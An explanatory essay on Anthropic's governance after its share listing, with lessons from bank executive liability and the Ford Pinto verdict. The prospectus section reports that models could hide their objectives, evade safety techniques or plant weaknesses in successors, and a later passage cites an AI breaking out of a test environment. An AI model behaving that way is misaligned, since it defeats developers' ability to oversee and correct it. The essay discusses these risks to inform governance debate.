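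Under the 2023 plan, the trust would first elect one of five directors and eventually three. By October 2026, the board had seven seats and the trust elected four, although one of those four had been empty since May. This account comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which a pseudonymous writer based on the company's charter. Before the listing, the trust could therefore fill a majority of the board without anyone else's approval.

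The new structure gives the trust less power. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three directors, other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without consent from the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), two days before the shares started trading. Its cover page describes the trust as "generally" able to elect and remove a majority of the board, presumably because the trust needs the committee's consent for the seventh seat.

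Each group's power comes from its own class of shares.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | A few specific matters | No |
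| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

If most of the founders agree, they can therefore choose all three of the directors that shareholders elect. If not, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and outside investors may decide the result. New shares do not dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. They lose it only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

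### Who could stop a dangerous release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model whose release, like the hypothetical company's project, has a 98 percent chance of gaining $200 billion and a 2 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. Anthropic's executives want to release the model. The three directors the trust elected want to stop them, but the three the founders elected do not.

The directors might not get a vote in time. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees can't step in because they have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, has a safety committee that can halt a release directly.

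Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both, so the directors it appointed would probably hear about the danger. They could then ask the whole board to order the executives to wait, and the seventh director would cast the deciding vote.

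| Seventh director | Vote on stopping the release | Result | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to stop it | 4–3 in favour | Anthropic waits | The founders cannot remove the seventh director alone |
| Wants to release it | 3–4 against | Release goes ahead | The trust cannot remove the seventh director alone |
| Seat is empty | 3–3 | Release probably goes ahead | The trust can nominate someone, and the committee can refuse |

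A tied board vote helps the executives. If they don't need the board's approval, directors who object need a majority to stop them, and three votes out of six are not enough. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could also break ties. If that rule survived the listing, a founder-led committee could help its side by leaving the seventh seat empty.

The trust is even weaker if its own directors support the release. It can replace them, but that takes time, and it still needs a fourth vote. Gadinis likewise argues that removing directors would take effort and that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority. They would do better to choose stubborn directors in the first place.

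Suppose the seventh director votes to stop the release, but the founders are determined to go ahead. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have money at stake, since options and unvested stock awards cover about 2.8 billion shares, worth some $236 billion at the listing price before the cost of exercising the options. A successful release would add tens of billions. But some employees are also frightened of the technology, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks showed when they backed Jacob Coxon in September, and they might refuse to help overrule the trust.

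Staff can have a lot of influence even without a vote. OpenAI's board acted within its legal rights when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but an employee revolt and investor pressure brought him back within four days. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure if they blocked a release that would make thousands of the company's employees richer. Employees could also revolt against a dangerous release, and might stop it faster than any board vote.

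Outside shareholders have little say in this. Anthropic told them that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of a shareholder vote. A group with $2 million of stock could sue after the board decided, but it would probably lose whether the board chose to wait or to release. The seventh director could defend a vote to wait by citing the $50 trillion, and a vote to release by citing an honest belief that the danger was small.

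### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that list shares in the United States must describe the risks of investing in them. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

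Some of the more specific warnings are about Anthropic itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cites a passage on how much of the company's code and research, including safety research, its own models now produce. A model with the wrong aims could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. Anthropic added that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that it may therefore become less able to measure how well they follow their developers' intentions. It also said that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

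Chakravorti objects that Anthropic counts these dangers only as costs to itself and its shareholders. The passage on safety incidents supports him. In it, Anthropic explains that a disaster involving any company's AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, which "could adversely affect our business". A prospectus has no place for an estimate of other people's losses. In the invented release, shareholders could lose the company's $1.1 trillion, and other people could lose about 45 times as much.

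This is mostly a complaint about securities law, which is meant to protect investors. Chakravorti accepts that the prospectus is unusually thorough in doing so. He thinks a company with a public mission should also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He has built a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam. His examples include a Dutch resident wrongly flagged for fraud by an algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills faded through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. These are real harms, but they happened at other organisations and none is catastrophic. The proposal would be more useful for large dangers if it required a developer to publish its own estimates of the chance of a disaster and of how much of the damage it could pay for.

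The warnings could still help victims eventually, because a developer that has described a danger to investors can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Anthropic evidently recognizes this, since it lists among its risks that its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation".

Mowshowitz complains instead that the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, to make the company sound normal. If he is right about the last point, investors may have bought shares in a more cautious company than they realise.

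### Giving away some of the gains

Anthropic has promised at least 5 percent of its stock to a Public Benefit Fund. Its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Ortutay, or 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, according to Lichtenberg. The fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price. Each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so each would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. The seven founders would give $112 billion in total. Together with the fund, that is $182 billion, or about 14 percent of the company including options and unvested awards, compared with the 26 percent of OpenAI that the OpenAI Foundation got.

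The pledges spread the gains more evenly, but how much more depends largely on where the money goes. A gift to medical research in one country does little for people in other countries who might die in an AI catastrophe.

They do much less about losses. The fund's shares, like the OpenAI Foundation's, would probably collapse in value if its company caused a $50 trillion disaster. A charitable pledge also doesn't give an injured person a right to any of the money. Selling the shares early and keeping the proceeds in safe assets would help protect the fund's value, but even the full $182 billion would cover less than half a percent of the harm.

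The founders' pledge reduces a founder's possible gain and possible loss by the same proportion, so money alone gives her no more reason to be careful. At 98 to 2 odds, a founder with $20 billion in shares can expect to gain about $3.2 billion from the release, after allowing for the chance of losing everything. With $4 billion, she can expect to gain about $640 million. The pledge could still matter if she weighs the money against things that do not shrink with it, such as her life, reputation or conscience. On the other hand, a founder who cares about what the $16 billion she has pledged will achieve may see a rising share price as a way to do more good.

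Giving shares away would not reduce the founders' control either. Their votes come from the Class F share, and Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say in how to cast its votes. This arrangement has some merit, because the founders will eventually own less of the profit and so would gain less from a dangerous release than ordinary shareholders with the same votes.

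### Protection from shareholders, and from whom else

The best argument for Anthropic's structure is that shareholders can't force it to take a risk its directors think is wrong. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, replace the trust's directors or easily win a lawsuit over a cautious decision. When the founders' special share disappears, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace all the directors outside the trust's control.

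The same protection would cover a reckless decision, so the outcome depends on the judgment of a few people. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", and that someone surrounded by this belief might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Delaware law would protect a board that made this mistake honestly.

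Anthropic also faces pressure from competitors, not only from shareholders. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Votes can stop investors from ending such a commitment, but they don't remove the pressure from a rival that is about to release a better model. Kreps wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their safeguards as they compete with Chinese models that answer almost anything.

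Anthropic also has to pay its suppliers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company has $895 billion of computing commitments. That is about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue. To pay these bills, Anthropic needs to grow very quickly, even if every trustee and founder would accept lower profits.

Anthropic can afford some precautions in the meantime. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion before the listing. With the $79 billion from new shares, it could have paid for the $100 billion precaution in the hypothetical example, but a long pause would cost much more. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but that a slowdown had to cover the whole industry. It also said that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to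 use AI to build better AI.

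## Making bankers personally liable, and what it suggests for AI executives and staff

OpenAI's profit cap limited what investors could gain, and Anthropic's trust affects who sits on the board. Neither takes money from the people who make a reckless decision. Lawmakers have tried to do that to bankers for two centuries, because shareholders and managers profit when risky loans succeed, while depositors, taxpayers and other businesses bear much of the loss when the loans fail. Frontier developers divide gains and losses in much the same way. Banks also fail often enough for economists to compare the effects of different liability rules.

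### Shareholders who had to pay twice

In 1817 American states began to adopt double liability for bank shareholders. If a bank failed, a shareholder who had invested $100 could lose it and owe up to another $100 towards the bank's debts. Congress applied the rule to national banks in the 1860s, and it lasted until the 1930s.

Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder liability and bank failure*, tested the rule's effect during the Great Depression. Some states had kept ordinary limited liability for the banks they regulated, so the economists could compare about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring states with different rules. The limited-liability banks got into distress 29 percent more often. In a summary with the same title, Aldunate (2021) adds that these banks were 69 percent more likely to be taken over and 20 percent more likely to close for good. The states with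 limited liability did not regulate banks more weakly in other ways.

Why they did worse is less clear. Just before the Depression, they had no more debt and no less cash than the other banks. They may have made riskier loans, or gambled after their first losses in the hope of recovering. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw money from banks whose owners were not personally liable, which would explain some of the difference.

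*Double Liability at Early American Banks* provides some contrary evidence from an earlier period. It finds that increasing shareholders' liability led banks to borrow more relative to their own capital. This may be because creditors felt safer and watched the banks less closely.

Collecting the money was difficult. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) reports that the officials who wound up failed national banks demanded $181 million from shareholders and collected $95 million, or 52 percent. This made up 16 percent of what depositors and other creditors recovered. Some insiders had only pretended to sell their shares to associates who could not pay.

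Suppose double liability applied to the hypothetical $1 trillion company, whose project has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. Most modern shares have a face value of a fraction of a cent, so the law would have to base liability on what the shares are worth. If shareholders paid the additional $1 trillion in full, the precaution that halves the risk would be worth $22 billion to them, compared with $12 billion without double liability. If they paid 52 percent, it would be worth about $17 billion. Either way, they would not spend $100 billion on it.

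Double liability may have done more good before banks failed than after. Of the 14,394 national banks the government chartered over 72 years, 5,907 closed voluntarily. According to Tufts and Tufts, researchers see this as a sign that the rule worked. Managers often owned much of the stock and knew the bank's condition best, so they had good reason to close it while it could still pay everyone. Some of those banks probably closed for other reasons. An AI company's managers would face a similar choice when deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model before it did more damage than the company could pay for.

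Aldunate suspects that double liability worked mainly through these managers, and that it would have less effect in a company with thousands of small shareholders. If so, lawmakers could exempt ordinary investors and focus liability on the people in charge.

### Bankers whose wives' property was safe

A change in marriage law in nineteenth-century New England provides a closer test of what managers do when they have less to lose. Traditionally, a husband controlled his wife's property, and his creditors could pursue it. New laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect, so a newly married banker could keep his wife's wealth from creditors if his bank failed, while a colleague who had married earlier could not.

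*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks run by these two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Newly married bankers might have differed in other ways, such as age, but the effects were largest for those whose liability had fallen the most, which suggests that the laws caused them.

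An AI executive could likewise put money in a spouse's name or in a trust. A law that made executives personally liable would have to reach those assets, or it might restrain only those without good legal advice.

### What the bankers of 2008 kept

After the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, many commentators argued that bad incentives could not have been the cause, because the banks' executives had lost fortunes. Bear Stearns's chairman held 5.6 million shares, worth $963 million at their peak and $61 million when he sold them after the collapse. Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper.

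Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at each bank had already taken out.

| 2000 to 2008, top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
| Total | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |
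| Value of their holdings in early 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |

Neither bank took back any of the bonuses. Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money, while the executives came out well ahead. Bebchuk and colleagues don't claim that this caused the collapse. The executives kept a lot of stock to the end, so they evidently didn't expect the collapse. But they could profit from good short-term results even if the same decisions led to disaster later.

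*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) gives a reason to doubt that making executives hold more stock would help. It measured how much the wealth of chief executives at 95 American banks rose or fell with the share price in 2006. The typical chief held stock and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse in the crisis. A one-standard-deviation larger stake, which is a substantial but not extreme difference, went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Banks whose chiefs had more options or larger cash bonuses did no worse than others, and the chiefs as a group did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis.

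This is a correlation, and chief executives with large stakes may have run different kinds of bank. But we would expect it if stock makes managers think like shareholders, who like risks when other people bear part of the losses. An AI founder with $20 billion in shares could lose an enormous amount, but by the arithmetic for the hypothetical company, she still does better by going ahead.

### Holding pay back and taking it back

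Regulators responded to the crisis by delaying part of bankers' bonuses, so that a bank could cancel the unpaid part if a decision turned out badly. They also introduced clawbacks, which let a bank demand back money it has already paid.

Britain used to make some senior bankers wait up to eight years for a full bonus. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, cut this to four years in October 2025, partly, it said, to help British banks compete for staff (PRA, 2025). The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), which sets out the new rules, cites an internal analysis of recent cases. About 70 percent of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three.

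Four years therefore seems long enough for most cases, but a bank can cancel less of the bonus each year. From a bonus of £1 million, it must hold back 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest, or £468,000. It can release this in four yearly instalments of £117,000. If the problem emerges after three and a half years, the bank can cancel only the last instalment and must try to claw back the other £883,000.

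A PRA rule makes bonuses subject to clawback for at least seven years after the award, though on narrower grounds than for cancelling unpaid bonuses. Markets Media reports that this period can be extended to ten years for senior managers when an investigation is under way. It also describes a loophole. If a banker leaves and her old bank cancels her unpaid bonus, her new employer may pay her the same amount. AI companies that compete fiercely for researchers would be tempted to do the same.

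There is less evidence that these tools make banks safer than there is for double liability. Aldunate thinks the Depression results suggest that they would work, because bank managers at the time usually held a lot of stock and so had more to lose under double liability. But double liability took money that bankers had outside the bank, while cancelling a bonus takes only money that the bank has promised them. Strict rules on bonuses can also backfire if banks respond by paying higher salaries, which they can't easily cut after a failure. The PRA hopes its shorter waiting period for bonuses will help reverse the trend towards higher salaries.

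### Paying executives in company debt

Another idea is to pay executives partly in the company's own debt. A lender's return is fixed however well the company does, so an executive who holds its debt gains little from a gamble.

Suppose an executive of the hypothetical company owns $100 million of its stock. The project has a 98 percent chance of raising the value of her stock by $20 million and a 2 percent chance of making it worthless, so she can expect to gain $17.6 million. If the company owed her $100 million instead, she would gain nothing from success and could expect to lose $2 million, so she would oppose the project.

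Holding debt instead of stock would also lead her to support the $100 billion precaution. As a shareholder, she would bear $10 million of its cost and gain only $1.2 million. As a lender, she would bear none of the cost, because the company could still repay her, and she would gain $1 million from the lower risk. But a mixture of stock and debt would have to be almost 90 percent debt before she made the right choice in either case. Any frontier developer would find it hard to recruit on those terms while its rivals offered shares.

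An executive paid only in debt could also be too cautious. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1 percent, society could expect to gain about $150 billion from the project, but she would still gain nothing. Debt does little to prevent smaller accidents. If the company had to pay $2 billion to the victims of the poisoned water supply, its shares might fall, but it would still repay its debts in full.

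### Britain's named managers

In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016. Regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to carry them out. The bank checks that the next tier of risk-takers are fit for their jobs.

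The government dropped an earlier plan to presume that a manager was responsible unless she could prove otherwise. It did make reckless bank management a crime, but only if the bank fails. Greg Brandman, a lawyer quoted in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law*, expected people to see the offence largely as a political move.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of 140 financial firms, about 95 percent of which said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the PRA was assessing its own rules by asking the firms it supervises, and it could not tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after failures. Mondaq describes an industry survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions, which also found more caution about risk but less evidence of change among other staff. Hickman's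 *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023) concludes that the regime is sound in principle but falls short in practice. None of these sources shows how much money the regime has saved, if any.

### What would trigger a loss at an AI company

Bad loans eventually show up in a bank's accounts, but an AI developer could take a serious risk of catastrophe many times without losing anything. A pay rule triggered only by a disaster would therefore almost never apply. The rule would need to cover more common warning signs, such as an AI system breaking out of a test environment. It could also apply when a company releases a model without the tests its own safety plan requires, or when executives hide an incident from regulators.

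In the water company example, an engineer loads the wrong settings file and nobody checks it. Under a regime like Britain's, one named manager would be responsible for keeping tests away from real networks. Suppose an accident would cost her $5 million in unpaid bonuses. A second engineer who halves the annual risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 would save her an average of $5,000 a year. The engineer costs $1 million, but she would still want to hire him or her because the company pays the salary.

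Deciding how long to hold the money is harder. Nobody has figures for AI like the PRA's for banks. Some failures become obvious within days, but the weaknesses that Anthropic fears a model could plant in its successors might stay hidden for years. Four years from the date of a bonus could easily be too short. A company could instead count from the date it retires the model, although staff would then wait longest to be paid for the most successful models.

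Lawmakers have also considered criminal penalties for individuals, as in the Hawley-Murphy bill on AI hacking. An early version of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers removed the perjury penalty before passing the bill. It would have punished someone for lying about safety even if no accident followed, whereas Britain's crime of reckless management applies only if a bank fails.

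### Selling shares after the listing

Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's listing created a public market for its shares, so its staff will be able to sell far more of their stock as restrictions on early sales expire. They could then take out large sums long before anyone knows how the venture will turn out, as the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman did.

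A ban on selling would do little about this. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in the hypothetical company's stock, and the price jumps 20 percent when the project starts because investors overlook the danger. If she sells at once, she makes $2 million. If she has to hold the stock until the outcome is known, her expected gain falls by only $240,000, to $1.76 million, so she still wants the project to go ahead.

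The ban would at least leave the company something to cancel if she broke a safety rule. The $236 billion of shares covered by options and unvested awards at Anthropic's listing is more than 100 times the damages in the water company example. But if a catastrophe destroyed the company, the shares would already be worthless, so the threat to cancel them would add no deterrent.

A company could give staff more to lose in that case by requiring them to keep part of the proceeds from each sale in government bonds for several years. If the company could not pay the damages it owed, staff would forfeit the bonds to victims. This would work much like paying staff in company debt, except that the bonds would keep their value if the company collapsed.

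| | $2 billion accident | $3 trillion disaster | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling unvested shares | Can deter | Adds almost nothing | No effect |
| Pay in company debt | Little effect | Can deter | No effect |
| Forfeiting sale proceeds | Only if the rules cover smaller accidents | Can deter | No effect |
| Penalties for skipping precautions | Can deter | Can deter | Can deter, if regulators act beforehand |

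The table assumes that the company is worth $1 trillion and that courts still function after the $3 trillion disaster. The threat of a penalty after extinction can't add to developers' existing fear of death. Before any disaster, a regulator could still fine or dismiss an executive for skipping a test, and that might reduce the risk of extinction along with smaller dangers, but the regulator would have to know which tests matter.

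### A penalty smaller than the harm

Personal liability is almost useless as a source of compensation for a very large disaster, because even the richest executives could pay for only a tiny part of the damage. Anthropic's seven founders together held about $140 billion of stock at the listing price, which is less than 0.3 percent of the damage from a $50 trillion disaster.

Personal liability can deter decision-makers if it outweighs what they stand to gain, even if it is smaller than the harm. The executive with $100 million in stock would turn down the project if a catastrophe would cost her another $880 million, and the same threat would persuade her to support the $100 billion precaution. For a manager with $1 million in stock, a further loss of $8.8 million would be enough. For a manager with a fixed salary and no stock, almost any penalty would be enough.

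Personal liability should therefore work best on people who own little of the company, such as safety managers and outside directors, but they may not have the power to stop a release. To be deterred, a founder with $20 billion in stock would have to face an additional loss of $176 billion, far more than she could pay. Only a non-financial penalty, such as prison, might deter her, and only if she thought a conviction was likely. If she saw a one in ten chance of conviction after a disaster, she would have to fear the sentence ten times as much as if conviction were certain.

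The person responsible also has to bear these penalties personally. If the company reimburses its executives or buys insurance for them, its shareholders pay instead, and they already have an incentive to take too much risk.

### Hiding incidents and leaving the job

People who could lose millions over an incident have a reason to hide it if they keep the money when nobody finds out. An AI manager who loses her bonus whenever someone discovers a break-out has that reason. In New England, bankers with more personal liability were quicker to admit losses, but they would have had to help pay for the bank's failure whether they admitted the losses early or late, so delay could only make their position worse.

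A company could reduce this temptation by letting managers keep most of their pay if they report an incident promptly, and taking all of it if they conceal one. It would also have to protect junior staff who report their managers. Junior staff have the most information about incidents, and without protection their pay would depend on the managers who have the most reason to conceal them.

Personal liability may also drive away careful people. When Britain's regime began in 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior roles or playing down their importance. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) described less interest in senior jobs and more defensive behaviour. By 2020 the PRA found that the initial nervousness had faded,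 although some people still worried that banks would avoid risk by appointing managers similar to those they already had.

The problem could be worse in AI because people disagree so much about the danger. Suppose an executive would lose $50 million if a model caused a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent would see an expected cost of $5 million and might refuse the job. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would see an expected cost of $50,000 and accept, so the company would end up with the executive who worried least.

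A duty to take reasonable steps avoids much of this, because careful people can expect to meet it even if they think the technology is dangerous. The rules for unpaid shares would need to change too. If companies held pay back for longer, people who resigned over safety, as Jacob Coxon did, would lose even more unless an independent body could let them keep what they had earned.

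## Profit as an aggravating factor: the Ford Pinto verdict

The remedies discussed so far treat profit as an incentive that leads people to take too much risk. Many people also think that seeking profit makes a risk-taker more blameworthy. If two companies exposed the public to the same danger, one for money and the other for a different reason, these people would blame the first company more. American law partly reflects this view, and the most famous example is a lawsuit over the Ford Pinto.

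### The fire and the fuel tank

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Ford Pinto on a California freeway with a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The car stalled in the middle lane, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. The impact drove the Pinto's fuel tank forward onto a flange or bolt that punctured it, and burning fuel filled the interior. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with disfiguring burns and needed years of surgery.

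According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's tests, the tank leaked after impacts at 21 miles per hour. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision with a Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The Galaxie that hit Gray's Pinto had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead with the design to save money.

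In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation that came to about $2.5 million after deductions. The trial judge thought this excessive and cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. Ford appealed and lost. The reduced award equalled about 31 hours of Ford's 1976 profits, whereas the original would have taken about 46 days. (The appeal court called the reduced award "far from excessive" as a deterrent, but it had put the award's share of Ford's profits about ten times too low.)

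### Why the court cared about profit

To win punitive damages, Grimshaw had to prove malice. Ford argued that malice meant wanting to hurt someone. The court held that consciously disregarding a probable injury was enough, so a company that ignored a known danger out of laziness could also act with malice.

Profit mattered more to the size of the award. The court said Ford had shown "conscious and callous disregard of public safety in order to maximize corporate profits", which made its conduct extremely reprehensible. It also worried that a manufacturer might find it cheaper to compensate victims than to fix a defect. That concern about deterrence would justify a larger penalty even if the managers were no worse than other people.

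The U.S. Supreme Court was more explicit about blame in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a case about the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. It wrote that acting to increase profit "represents an enhanced degree of punishable culpability". It cited an Alaska law that sets a higher limit on punitive damages when the defendant acted for financial gain and knew the consequences. It also described the English rule, which allows punitive damages when a defendant expected to make more from a wrong than it would have to pay in compensation. That rule fits the deterrence argument better because it compares the profit with the likely compensation. The Court considered Exxon's conduct reckless but not exceptionally blameworthy, and limited punitive damages to $507.5 million, the same as the compensation.

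### The memo that Ford did not write about the Pinto

Many people know the case for a memo in which Ford supposedly decided that letting customers burn was cheaper than fitting an $11 part. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the story famous. According to the article, Ford waited eight years to improve the car because a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life showed that earlier changes wouldn't be profitable. The memo does exist, and it compares a cost of $137 million for modifying 12.5 million vehicles with a benefit of $49.5 million from preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It values each death at $200,000.

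Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the popular account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo in 1973, years after designing the Pinto, to persuade the federal safety regulator not to adopt a stricter rule. The memo dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered vehicles from every American manufacturer. The $200,000 was the regulator's figure for what a death cost society, not Ford's estimate of what it would pay in court.

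The appeal court relied on a different financial report, from 1971. In it, Ford's engineers recommended saving $10.9 million on the 1974 and 1975 models by waiting until 1976 to add protective layers to fuel tanks. The report is decent evidence of Ford's attitude, but it can't explain the design of Gray's car, a 1972 model.

Mother Jones estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, but Schwartz cited a regulator's count of 27 deaths in rear-end fires. WardsAuto, a car industry publication, later used Schwartz's study to correct its own remark about exploding Pintos.

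Schwartz thought that a package of changes costing about $9 would have made the car appreciably safer, and that Ford had plausibly rejected it to save money, knowing that more people might die. He also warned against treating the appeal court's account as neutral history, because the law required the judges to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. Ford had argued at trial that the Galaxie was travelling at more than 50 miles per hour, in which case a better tank might not have saved Gray.

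Even if Ford traded safety for money, the trade was not necessarily wrong. Fitting the $15.30 package to two million Pintos would have cost about $31 million, or $1.1 million for each of the 27 deaths. The regulator valued a life at $200,000, and by that standard the package was not worth the money. Today's value of about $10 million a life is roughly $1.3 million in 1972 dollars. By that standard, the package was worth the money if it would have prevented nearly all the deaths, or if injuries to survivors like Grimshaw are also counted. A charity that built the same car and used the regulator's figure would have made the same decision as Ford.

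### Jurors who punish the calculation

Under negligence law, people are often expected to weigh the cost of a precaution against the danger. Legal scholar Barbara Ann White contrasts the Grimshaw court's condemnation of cost-benefit analysis with a court formula for negligence that requires this balancing. A company that follows the formula can therefore give a jury a reason to punish it.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident case, and the cases varied in whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand. Analysing the risk made punitive damages more likely, even when the analysis was sound. Jurors set higher penalties when the company had placed a higher value on life, as government agencies do. Viscusi's explanation is that the company's figure acted as an anchor, pulling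 the jurors' own figures towards it.

This could affect real trials. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly, Viscusi notes, because the company had compared the cost of design changes with the cost of burn injuries. In two further experiments (Viscusi 2002, in *Punitive Damages*), mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, although the amount depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. The jurors also could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

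MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that after the Pinto scandal, nobody should be surprised by Viscusi's first result. He then repeated the legend that Ford had rejected an $11 repair. If a specialist on juries still believed it, some of the mock jurors probably did too.

The experiments may also be weaker evidence about profit than they seem. A company that has analysed a danger knows about it, and most people think it worse to ignore a known danger than an unknown one. That judgment is reasonable, and the Grimshaw court's definition of malice depends on it. But it cannot justify a larger penalty for a company that valued its customers' lives more highly, so that part of the result looks like bias.

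It also gives companies a reason not to investigate. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) blames hostile courts for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety, which a 2014 recall of faulty ignition switches exposed. He wants companies to value life more highly and the law to protect their risk analyses. The argument for giving AI developers some immunity is similar. But legal protection could also hide evidence that victims need. Without Ford's crash tests, Grimshaw could hardly have proved that the company knew the tank was dangerous.

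### Does profit make everything worse?

Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017), in *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, studied attitudes to profit more directly, in seven experiments. In the first two, according to a summary by Bhattacharjee's business school, the Rotterdam School of Management, the more profit people thought a large American company made, the more harmful they thought it was, and they judged whole industries the same way. In the third, people expected a hypothetical organisation to do more harm if it was described as "for-profit" instead of "non-profit".

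People could see how profit might tempt a company to hurt others but tended to overlook how it might lead a company to serve them. In the last three studies, whose results are quoted by the Acton Institute, which promotes free markets, prompting people to consider the long-run incentives that profit creates weakened their hostility. Prompting them to think about the short run made no difference.

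Hostility to profit can be costly. In the Tuck School of Business article *Loving Capitalism, Hating Profit*, Bhattacharjee says people seem to feel profit "makes everything worse". The article describes a breast cancer charity that dropped a for-profit fundraising company after a public outcry. The charity's revenue fell by $60 million when it organised its own walks.

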